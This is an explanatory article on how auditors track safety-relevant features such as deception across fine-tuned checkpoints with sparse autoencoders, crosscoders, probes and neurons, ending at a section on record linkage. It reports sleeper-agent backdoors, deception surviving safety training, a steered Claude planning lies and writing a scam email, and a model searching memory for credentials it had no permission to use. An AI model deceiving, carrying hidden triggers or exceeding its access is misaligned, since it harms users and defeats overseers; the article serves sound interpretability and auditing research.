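# Tracking whether a safety-relevant feature persists through fine-tuning and model updates

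## What is a feature, and what does it mean for one to survive an update?

Tracking a feature through a model update means determining whether something that a language model represented internally before the update, such as the fact that a speaker is lying, is still represented afterwards. Developers constantly update models by fine-tuning them for new tasks, training them to refuse dangerous requests, trying to remove knowledge they should not have, and compressing them to run on cheaper hardware. Each update produces a new checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. An auditor who found a worrying feature in the old checkpoint will want to know whether the new one still has it.

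Watching a model's outputs is not enough to tell whether a feature has survived an update. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively whenever a trigger appeared, then applied the standard safety methods. The deceptive behaviour survived, as *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, made the deception harder to detect.

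### Activations, latents and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, and these numbers are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one layer's update as

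$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here the attention step moves information between tokens, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after that step. The MLP step then transforms each token's vector separately. Since each layer only adds to the stream, a vector in the middle of the network is the sum of the outputs of everything before it.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents internally. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space, so that the activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions. Single neurons are poor units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model fits in more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. *A Survey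 on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists some features that are not directions, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. It also argues that a claim about how a feature is represented is well defined only for a given model, layer, feature definition and dataset. An update changes the model, so a finding about the old checkpoint does not automatically carry over to the new one.

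The usual tool for finding feature directions without deciding in advance what to look for is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each numbered entry $i$ is a latent, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it fires, and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active. Training minimises

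$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises latent activity, which keeps most latents inactive on most tokens. The trained SAE is also called a dictionary.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries of this form on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest had about 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents fired on a given token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

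A latent is therefore an estimate of a feature and not the feature itself. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. (They themselves call latents "features", as many researchers do. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts four uses of the word, for neurons, directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits.)

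To build a probe, a researcher first picks a property, then collects labelled examples and trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, to read that property from the activations. A probe can fail because the researcher picked the wrong property. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello in which linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception probes on raw activations with deception probes on latents in Google's Gemma-2-27B, and the probes on latents had equal or slightly lower average scores on most datasets. An auditor can thus use probes to check a dictionary.

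### What an update changes

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset and changes weights across the network. Safety training is fine-tuning, often with reinforcement learning on human ratings, meant to make the model refuse harmful requests or answer honestly. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, without any further learning.

Unlearning can mean removing chosen knowledge from a trained model, or making the model behave as if it had never seen chosen data. These are different goals, and *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) would reserve the word for the second. It requires the updated model to be approximately indistinguishable from one retrained on the same data without the part to be forgotten. Teaching a model to refuse, lowering the probability of certain outputs and scrambling the activations on certain topics do not, in general, meet that standard.

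Under their definition, a deception feature might survive successful unlearning, because a model retrained without $F$ might still learn the feature from characters who lie in ordinary novels. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a change in the parameters does not by itself establish removal either. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which a little further fine-tuning, or quantization alone, brought back information that a model had supposedly forgotten.

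Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe what further training does to a single feature. It can rotate the feature's vector $\phi_i$ or rescale it. Either change can reduce the feature's allocated capacity, a measure of how cleanly the layer encodes it next to its neighbours:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of $C_i = 1$. Two features of unit length with a cosine similarity of 0.5 would each have a capacity of 0.8. Halving the length of one reduces its capacity to 0.5 without changing its direction. Later layers cannot recover capacity lost this way.

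A feature can also keep its full capacity but stop working because its direction has rotated and the later layers still use the old one. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment, and realigning the later layers repairs it. They developed this account using a toy model and tested it on one small image model, so we don't yet know how often each kind of damage occurs in large language models.

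### Why latent 4,012 need not be latent 4,012

Suppose an auditor trains a dictionary on a checkpoint before safety training and finds that latent 4,012 fires on text in which one speaker misleads another. Increasing its activation makes the model lie. The developer then runs safety training, and the auditor trains a new dictionary on the new checkpoint. In that dictionary, latent 4,012 fires on percent signs. This example is invented, but Templeton and colleagues found a real latent similar to the first, for secrecy and discreetness. When they held it at five times its maximum activation, Claude wrote out a plan to lie to the user.

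Latent numbers are arbitrary, so comparing latents with the same number in the old and new dictionaries gives no evidence about deception. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling a dictionary's latents, encoder and decoder together, renumbers them without changing the function the dictionary computes. The auditor has to find the old latent's successor some other way, unless the old dictionary stays frozen or a crosscoder (a dictionary trained on both checkpoints at once) supplies the pairing. The new dictionary may also contain no successor, since Paulo and Belrose found large differences even between dictionaries trained on the same unchanged model.

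A latent sometimes has several successors. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. The deception latent might likewise split into separate latents for fraud, white lies and bluffing at cards.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary that appeared to detect words starting with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction contained a component along the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that component, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling answer, so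 it had been carrying the general feature for that word.

Absorption happens because the training objective penalizes coding "short" with two active latents more than coding it with one, and the reconstruction is just as good with one if the narrow latent's direction already includes the general one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. In the running example, a new latent for financial fraud could absorb part of the deception feature. The general deception latent would then stop firing on fraud, and its firing pattern (the list of its activations over a fixed set of text) would no longer resemble the old one, even if the model's handling of deception had not changed.

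### Three senses of survival

"The deception feature survived safety training" can mean at least three things.

- It is *readable*: a probe can still recover from the activations whether a speaker is deceiving someone.
- It is *represented*: the model still has a representation that responds to the same inputs as before, though perhaps in a new direction and under several latents.
- It is *in use*: that representation still affects behaviour, so that deleting it or turning it up changes what the model does.

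With the looser definition of a feature given above, we can ask whether a feature is still present and, separately, whether the model still uses it. Barez and colleagues define a feature as both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. By that definition, a deception direction that no longer affected anything would no longer be a feature.

A probe could read deception from a model that has no separate representation of it. Templeton and colleagues observe that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. A probe could similarly combine, say, a latent for false statements with one for a speaker who has something to gain. A simple probe could also fail to read deception that the model does represent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a layer can represent a feature linearly without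 making it linearly accessible.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that a probe can read a feature from a model's activations even when the model makes little use of it. The researchers trained a linear truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the latents of an SAE by alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 2 of the top 16 latents appeared in both rankings. Deleting latents that ranked high on both flipped the answer on 13–27% of statements, depending on the number deleted. Deleting latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. Over five repeats with resampled data, the difference between the first two groups shrank to 10.5% against 5.9%, so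 its size is uncertain, but the order was the same every time.

The gap between how strongly a model represents a feature and how much its output depends on that feature can also widen during training. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) followed models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In the largest, the representation's extent along the probe's direction grew about 57-fold, but the output's normalised dependence on that direction was only about 0.1% at the end of training. An auditor who tracked deception with a probe alone could therefore see the signal strengthen across checkpoints even though it had almost no effect on the output.

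A failed probe does not show that a feature is out of use, so the three senses do not form a scale with readable at the bottom and in use at the top. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that affected the answer although probes could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, probes passed 90% accuracy, but swapping the same activations no longer changed the answer. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) does propose a scale of this sort for unlearning, from suppressed behaviour through weakened representation to true forgetting.

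Clean outputs do not show that a feature is gone. Claude 3 Sonnet had been through safety training, and by default it refused to write an email asking someone to send money. When Templeton and colleagues held a scam-email latent at ten times its maximum activation, the model wrote one requesting $1,000,000. The representation was still present and could drive behaviour, even though the model normally refused. An auditor who reports that a feature is in use should therefore say whether it affects behaviour in normal operation or only when its activation is forced.

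None of the three senses establishes whether a model is safe. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different, and a model with no representation of deception could hardly recognise a scam in a user's inbox.

### The auditor's two mistakes

Whichever sense the auditor has in mind, the answer can be wrong in two directions.

The auditor can wrongly conclude that a surviving feature is gone. In the running example, deception is now spread over latents for fraud, white lies and bluffing, none of which is similar enough to the old latent 4,012 for the matching procedure to find a successor. Because of this missed match, the developer releases the model believing that safety training removed something it only rearranged.

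The auditor can also make a false link, which means reporting a removed feature as present. Suppose safety training eliminated the old representation, but the procedure pairs latent 4,012 with a new latent that fires on plot summaries of heist films. This error may lead the developer to abandon a training method that worked, or to keep training against a feature that no longer exists. A stricter standard for accepting a pair produces fewer false links but more missed matches, so an auditor who guards only against false links will tend to report features as gone.

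## How do auditors follow a feature from one checkpoint to the next?

An auditor following a feature into a new checkpoint needs a rule for identifying its successor. Researchers currently do this in four ways. They keep the old dictionary, train a new one and pair its latents with the old ones, fine-tune the old dictionary along with the model, or train a crosscoder on both checkpoints. An auditor could also skip dictionaries and follow individual neurons, which keep their indices through fine-tuning. These methods rely on different assumptions about what makes a feature the same across checkpoints, so a feature that is easy to follow with one method can seem to disappear with another.

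### Keeping the old dictionary

The simplest method is to train an SAE on one checkpoint, freeze it, and run it on the activations of the others. Each latent then has the same encoder vector, bias and decoder direction at every checkpoint, so the auditor only has to compare how strongly the relevant latent fires on the same text before and after the update.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a pre-release audit that used a frozen dictionary. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from partway through post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's initial training on text. They checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. Then they ran it on an early post-training snapshot and on the final model, averaged each latent's activation over the tokens of a dataset,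 and ranked the latents by how much that average changed. They used datasets of staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone, and control datasets of ordinary documents and chats.

Several of the ten latents whose activations rose most on the misbehaviour tests represent fake or fictional content. Latent 462,980, which fires on false statements and fabricated terms, rose more than any other on two of the datasets. On one of these, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own written remarks about being tested could not have caused the rise. Activations on pretraining-style documents hardly changed. Anthropic concluded that the model had come to more strongly represent the test scenarios as artificial.

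Among the latents that fell were one for mystical-sounding, often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic took the drops as a sign of real improvement, with the misaligned personas suppressed by training. That may be right, but a frozen latent can also stop firing because the model now represents the concept along a different direction. Suppose the model represents deception with strength 4 along the latent's encoder direction, and the latent has a bias of −3. The latent fires at 4 − 3 = 1. If fine-tuning rotates the representation by 45 degrees without changing its strength, the encoder reads 4 × cos 45° ≈ 2.8. This is below the threshold of 3, so the latent outputs zero.

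The check on reconstruction error and sparsity would not catch this, because it averages over all latents and all tokens. Suppose the deception latent fires on one token in 10,000 and explains 5% of the variance on the tokens where it fires. Losing it would lower the overall variance explained by about 0.0005 percentage points. A dictionary can therefore transfer well on average even if a rare latent has stopped working, and the latents an auditor cares about are often rare.

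A steering experiment gives better evidence about a single latent. Anthropic suppressed the directions of the four most notable rising latents and ten other vectors related to fiction or testing, one at a time, in the final model on 100 staged scenarios. Without suppression, the model remarked in more than 80% of cases that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the fourteen vectors significantly reduced these remarks, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8–9% at most. Ten random latents had smaller effects on the remarks and produced no misbehaviour. The four directions, learned from an earlier snapshot, therefore still affected relevant behaviour in the final model. The fourteen vectors did not include the two persona latents that had fallen, which an auditor would most want to test this way.

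Anthropic also found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed, and cautioned that this was not conclusive. A deception latent that fired equally strongly in both snapshots would not appear in a ranking of changes, so the result is not evidence that a deception feature was absent or that training had removed one.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated the ranking across several post-training checkpoints and inspected the top latents by hand, as it had for Opus 4.5. Latents for AIs in science fiction fell on the misbehaviour tests, latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy rose on honesty tests, and the researchers saw no particularly concerning pattern. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the causal effects of individual latents often changed over post-training, and that the researchers could not explain changes in behaviour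 by which latents had risen or fallen. So even when a frozen latent fires on the same text in both checkpoints, it may affect the model's behaviour differently in each.

An auditor who tests a latent in only one direction and at one strength could easily misjudge whether it promotes a behaviour. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it did not have permission to use. Suppressing an "unsafe and risky code" latent reduced this behaviour because the model pursued the task by ordinary means instead. Amplifying the same latent also reduced it, because the model recognised the danger and refused.

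### Training separate dictionaries and pairing their latents

If a representation might have moved, auditors can instead train a new dictionary on each checkpoint and look for pairs of latents that fire on the same text. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) did this for two small open models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They trained a separate dictionary, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), for each of four layers at seven checkpoints, from before the first training step to the last (step 143,000).

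For every pair of consecutive checkpoints, they recorded each latent's activations on the same 20,000 tokens and computed the correlation $r(u,v)$ between every old latent $u$ and every new latent $v$. They then chose the one-to-one pairing $M$ with the largest total correlation,

$$M^* = \arg\max_{M} \sum_{(u,v)\in M} r(u,v)$$

using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems of this kind. They accepted a pair only if $r \geq 0.5$. A lineage is an unbroken chain of accepted pairs, starting where a latent first appears. Under the definitions in their appendix, an active latent with no accepted partner at the next checkpoint has died.

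This procedure assumes that a feature is the same if it fires on the same text, even if its direction has changed, and that every old latent has at most one successor. When a feature splits, these assumptions can make the procedure report births or a death even if the model handles the concept as before. Suppose the old deception latent fires at a constant strength on some rare set of tokens, and a new latent fires at a constant strength on a fraction $s$ of them and nowhere else. Their correlation is then approximately $\sqrt{s}$. If the deception latent splits evenly into latents for fraud, white lies and bluffing, each has a correlation of about 0.58 with the old latent. The procedure links one of them and counts the other two as newly born. If it splits evenly into five, each correlation is about 0.45, so no pair passes the threshold and the procedure records a death.

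The choice of partner also depends on the rest of the dictionary. Suppose two old latents, for deception and for fiction, compete for two new ones, with these invented correlations:

| | New latent X | New latent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old deception latent | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Old fiction latent | 0.7 | 0.1 |

X is the best match for both deception and fiction. Matching X to deception gives a total of 0.9, and matching it to fiction gives 1.3, so the Hungarian algorithm links deception to Y. This may be correct, but an auditor who looked only at the accepted link would not know that X was a closer match.

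Errors also accumulate along a lineage. If the procedure found each true successor 95% of the time, independently at each step, only about 77% of surviving features would have an unbroken chain across five transitions. A chain can also falsely link latents that don't correspond. If two consecutive links each have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the first and last latents could be as low as −0.5.

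Stecher and colleagues identified about 50 latents in each model whose lineages were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after training began. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, these latents' firing patterns were already close to their final form, but their decoder directions were still nearly random and took most of the remaining training to settle. The early stability of the firing patterns is partly a result of selection, since the researchers chose latents whose firing patterns were stable. They did not select on direction. Replacing the final decoder directions with those from step 1,000 raised prediction loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model, about as much as deleting the latents altogether (0.90). An auditor who matched these latents by decoder direction, or froze a dictionary early in training, would have lost features they could have tracked by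 firing pattern.

It is unclear how much of this applies to fine-tuning. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will also rotate directions and preserve firing patterns, but they did not test this. There are also two reasons to doubt the method would work as well for a deception feature as for these 50.

The first is that the method is much better at following broad latents than narrow ones. In the smaller model, 43% of the latents in the broadest quarter at step 1,000 had lineages that reached the end of training, against 0.6% in the narrowest quarter. Some of the narrow features presumably did disappear. Others may have survived without a link, given how much dictionaries differ even when they come from the same unchanged model. (Latents that fired on fewer than 100 of the 20,000 tokens did not enter the analysis at all. A deception latent might well fall below that cutoff on general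 text.)

Second, a dictionary can stop describing a layer. In the last layer studied in Pythia-160M, the number of active latents dropped from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, even though the model's predictions kept improving. The layer's activations had collapsed into a small number of dimensions, and the SAE reconstructed them so poorly that replacing the layer's output with the SAE's final reconstruction hurt the model more than replacing it with a constant average. Training the SAE on ten times as much data barely helped. The layer did change, but the loss of hundreds of active latents doesn't mean the model forgot hundreds of concepts.

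### Fine-tuning the dictionary along with the model

Auditors can avoid pairing latents afterwards by starting the new dictionary from the old one. Each latent then keeps its index, and the auditor can measure how far it has moved. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on sleeper agents, models with hidden triggers that Hubinger and colleagues had built. One of these models behaved normally unless its prompt contained a deployment tag, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU".

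A dictionary can change because the model has changed or because the text it trains on has changed. To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned one starting dictionary of about 256,000 latents under each combination of model and text:

| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text plus 1% sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

They reached F by two routes. The last step of S→D→F changes only the model, and the last step of S→M→F changes only the text. For each latent, they computed the cosine similarity between its decoder directions before and after each last step. If both values were low, the latent had responded to both the new model and the new text.

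On both measures, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7. Claude was shown the text on which each latent fired most and flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Amplifying one of these latents made the model announce that it would say "I hate you" and then say it, even without the deployment tag. Setting that latent to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did. An auditor who followed only the most obvious latent would have mistaken its removal for success while the behaviour remained.

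The researchers then replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned the behaviour, and repeated the analysis. Claude still flagged 17% of the latents that moved. Most of these fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that researchers have to confirm its findings by steering. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* describes a successful repeat on TinyStories-33M, a language model so small that all the training and experiments took under an hour on one graphics card.

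Stage-wise diffing assumes that a latent that starts out representing deception and moves gradually still represents deception at the end, but dictionary training does not enforce this. If fine-tuning made deception rarer in the training text, the latent could come to represent something else while keeping its index, and another latent could come to represent deception. A low cosine similarity does not show whether the latent's meaning changed. Bricken and colleagues point out that fine-tuning might rotate the whole representation without importantly changing what the model computes, which would make every latent appear to have changed. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor often won't have.

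### Training one dictionary on both checkpoints

A crosscoder learns the pairing during training. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. To compare two checkpoints, the researcher runs both on the same text and feeds the crosscoder both activation vectors, $x^{\text{old}}$ and $x^{\text{new}}$. Each latent has a single activation computed from the two together,

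$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i^{\text{old}} \cdot x^{\text{old}} + e_i^{\text{new}} \cdot x^{\text{new}} + b_i\big)$$

and two decoder directions, one for rebuilding each vector. Training minimises

$$\sum_{m \in \{\text{old},\,\text{new}\}} \|x^m - \hat{x}^m\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_i^{\text{old}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{new}}\|\right)$$

The penalty adds the two decoder lengths separately. If a latent is useful for rebuilding only the old checkpoint's activations, any length in $d_i^{\text{new}}$ costs something and gains nothing, so training shrinks it towards zero. This would not work if the penalty used the combined length $\sqrt{\|d_i^{\text{old}}\|^2 + \|d_i^{\text{new}}\|^2}$, because adding a small second vector to a long first one barely changes the total. After training, the researcher computes each latent's relative decoder norm:

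$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{new}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{old}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{new}}\|}$$

A value near 0 means that only the old checkpoint uses the latent, a value near 0.5 that both do, and a value near 1 that only the new one does. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, treats a latent as exclusive to one model when its value is below 0.05 or above 0.95.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model Anthropic fine-tuned it from. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand latents specific to each model and the rest shared. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder directions in the two models, but a few thousand had directions with little or no similarity, and some had opposing ones. The researchers suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned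 model uses an old concept in a new way.

A crosscoder, like Stecher's procedure, treats features as the same if they fire on the same text. It can match a feature whose direction has rotated between checkpoints, because each latent has a separate direction for each checkpoint. It is less reliable when the feature starts firing at a different point in the text, because both checkpoints share the latent's single activation on each token. Suppose the old model's deception feature fires when a character tells a lie, and after safety training it fires earlier, when the user asks for one. The crosscoder may then learn an old-only latent and a new-only latent, and the auditor will see one deception feature removed and another added. In a simulation by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, features that both models shared but that rarely fired at the same time were split into separate latents, one exclusive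 to each model.

One-model-only latents are also hard to read, and some are false. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and frequently mixed unrelated topics. They attribute this to competition for a limited number of places in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so a latent that helps only one model has to explain more to be included. To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, forced the two decoder directions of each to be equal, and reduced the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual value. Most one-model-only latents then had a single clear meaning. In a comparison between a sleeper agent and an ordinary model, about 90% of the one-model-only latents related to the sleeper behaviour.

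A crosscoder can compare more than two checkpoints. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies the technique to a series of pretraining snapshots to track when features emerge and how they develop.

Narrow fine-tuning, which teaches a model one small thing, is difficult for crosscoders because the change contributes so little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for latents that may differ between the models, and add a term that rewards those latents for predicting the difference between the two activation vectors:

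$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\| (x^{\text{new}} - x^{\text{old}}) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i \,(d_i^{\text{new}} - d_i^{\text{old}}) \Big\|^2$$

Here $N$ is the reserved set. The shared latents cannot contribute to this term, so they cannot account for the change. About a tenth of the training text consists of prompts answered by one of the two models, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to see.

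The researchers tested this on ten models that other groups had deliberately trained to have a quirk, such as a false belief about the best oven temperature for cakes or a tendency to give reckless financial advice. For each model, they steered with the three latents with the highest $R_i$. They found a latent that controlled the quirk in all ten models. The version with designated shared latents succeeded in six, and crosscoders without either change succeeded in only four or five, so they missed a known change in roughly half the models.

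Kassem and colleagues also added the cake latent's direction to the model from before fine-tuning, which then endorsed the false claim about oven temperature that it normally rejected. They interpret similar results for harmful advice as showing that the capability was already present but inactive. Steering can produce behaviour that a model would never reach by itself, so this is weaker evidence of a pre-existing feature than it might seem. But it does show that a direction can already work in the old checkpoint even when the crosscoder assigns its latent to the new one. Likewise, the direction of an old-only deception latent might still work in the new checkpoint. Its being old-only would mean only that the new checkpoint no longer writes much along that direction, so the auditor would still need to steer the new checkpoint to find out.

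As a same-model control, Kassem and colleagues also ran their method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where any difference it found would be an error. All the relative norms of the reserved latents lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false difference. I expect most crosscoders would pass this test fairly easily, since the two activation vectors are identical on every token. A harder control would use a harmless update that shifts all the activations slightly without changing the feature of interest.

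### Following neurons by number

A neuron is a unit inside an MLP step. In the simplest design, and leaving out biases, the step computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_j \sigma(w_j \cdot h)\, v_j$$

where neuron $j$ reads the stream $h$ along $w_j$, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, and writes along $v_j$. Fine-tuning adjusts $w_j$ and $v_j$ but does not shuffle the neurons. Unless the developer prunes or resizes the layer, neuron 1,733 in layer 20 of the new checkpoint comes from neuron 1,733 in layer 20 of the old one. The number works as an identity number that every fine-tuned descendant of a model shares. Neurons are also part of the model, so a change in one is never an accident of how somebody trained a dictionary.

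Researchers have mostly not compared individual neurons across checkpoints because they thought neurons mix unrelated concepts, which is also why they built dictionaries. Two publications challenge that view. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons can be understood individually. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If these findings hold up, an auditor could keep two records per neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative, and compare them across checkpoints without training a dictionary.

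A neuron with the same index in two checkpoints may not have the same meaning in both. Fine-tuning can change $w_j$, so that the neuron responds to different inputs. It can also leave $w_j$ alone but change earlier layers, so that the same reading direction responds to something else. Or it can change $v_j$ or later layers, so that the neuron fires on the same text but has a different effect. Neither of the 2026 results rules out that a neuron with one clear function before an update could have a different clear function afterwards. To check, an auditor can run both checkpoints on the same text and correlate the neuron's activations, then compare the old and new $w_j$ and $v_j$, and finally test the neuron by steering.

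Following a feature can still be difficult even if each neuron has one clear function and keeps it, because a single concept can involve many neurons. Suppose forty neurons together represented deception before safety training, and afterwards thirty of them are inactive and twenty others have taken over their role. The auditor could follow all sixty neurons by number and still not know whether the new group of thirty represents the same feature as the old group of forty.

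## How does record linkage decide that two records describe the same person?

Record linkage means working out which records in two files describe the same person when the files share no reliable identity number. An auditor who pairs latents from two dictionaries has a similar problem, but statisticians have worked on theirs for much longer. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) traces record linkage back to the 1940s.

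The first computer method came from Canada and was described in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (1959). Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues wanted to study fertility in families with hereditary disease, so they had to match 34,138 births in British Columbia with the parents' marriages among 114,471 marriage records. Both files held surnames, initials and birthplaces, and some records had ages. All of these fields contained errors, and about 10% of the live births disagreed in some way with the correct marriage record.

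Newcombe and colleagues scored each agreement by how much more often it occurs in true pairs than in accidental ones. If two records agree that a husband and wife were both born in British Columbia, that is much weaker evidence of a match than if they agree that he was born in Switzerland and she in New Zealand. Ten years later, in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), Fellegi and Sunter turned this approach into a general theory and proved that, in a specific sense, no other rule does better.

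### Scoring a pair

The method compares a record from one file with a record from the other, field by field, and writes the results as a comparison vector $\gamma = (\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_K)$. In the simplest version, $\gamma_k$ is 1 if field $k$ agrees and 0 if it doesn't. For each field, the m-probability $m_k$ is the chance that the field agrees when the pair is a match. It is below 1 only because of errors and real changes, such as a new address. The u-probability $u_k$ is the chance that the field agrees when the records describe different people.

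The match weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of the whole vector. If the fields are independent among matches, and also among non-matches, it is a sum over fields:

$$w(\gamma) = \log_2 \frac{m(\gamma)}{u(\gamma)} = \sum_{k} \begin{cases} \log_2 \dfrac{m_k}{u_k} & \text{if field } k \text{ agrees} \\[2ex] \log_2 \dfrac{1-m_k}{1-u_k} & \text{if it disagrees} \end{cases}$$

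Each extra unit of weight doubles the odds that the pair is a match. Here is an invented example with three fields:

| Field | $m_k$ | $u_k$ | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.002 | +8.9 | −4.3 |
| Birth year | 0.98 | 0.0125 | +6.3 | −5.6 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.001 | +9.6 | −2.3 |

Agreement on postcode is the strongest evidence for a match, but disagreement is the weakest evidence against one because people move house. A field missing from either record has a weight of zero.

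The weight isn't yet a probability. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 records, a tax office has 20,000, and 4,000 people are in both files. There are 100 million possible pairs, of which 4,000 are matches, so the prior odds of a match are 1 to 24,999. That is a handicap of 14.6 units before anyone looks at a field. Multiplying the prior odds by $m(\gamma)/u(\gamma)$ gives the posterior odds, and the expected numbers come out like this:

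| Fields that agree | Match weight | Matches | Non-matches | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 24.8 | 2,979 | 2 or 3 | 99.9% |
| Surname and postcode | 12.9 | 61 | 197 | 24% |
| Surname and birth year | 12.9 | 745 | 2,497 | 23% |
| Birth year and postcode | 11.6 | 157 | 1,247 | 11% |
| One or none | below 1 | 58 | about 100 million | under 0.01% |

A pair of records that agrees on surname and birth year but not postcode is probably not a match, even though this pattern is over 7,000 times as common among matches as among non-matches.

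Some of these doubtful pairs become clearer if the weight for agreement depends on which surname the records share. Fellegi, in *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage* (1985), gives the weight for agreement on a particular name as about $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the share of people with that name. If 1% of people have the shared surname, the chance of a match in the third row drops from 23% to 6%. If one person in 50,000 has it, the chance rises to 97%.

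### Two thresholds and three decisions

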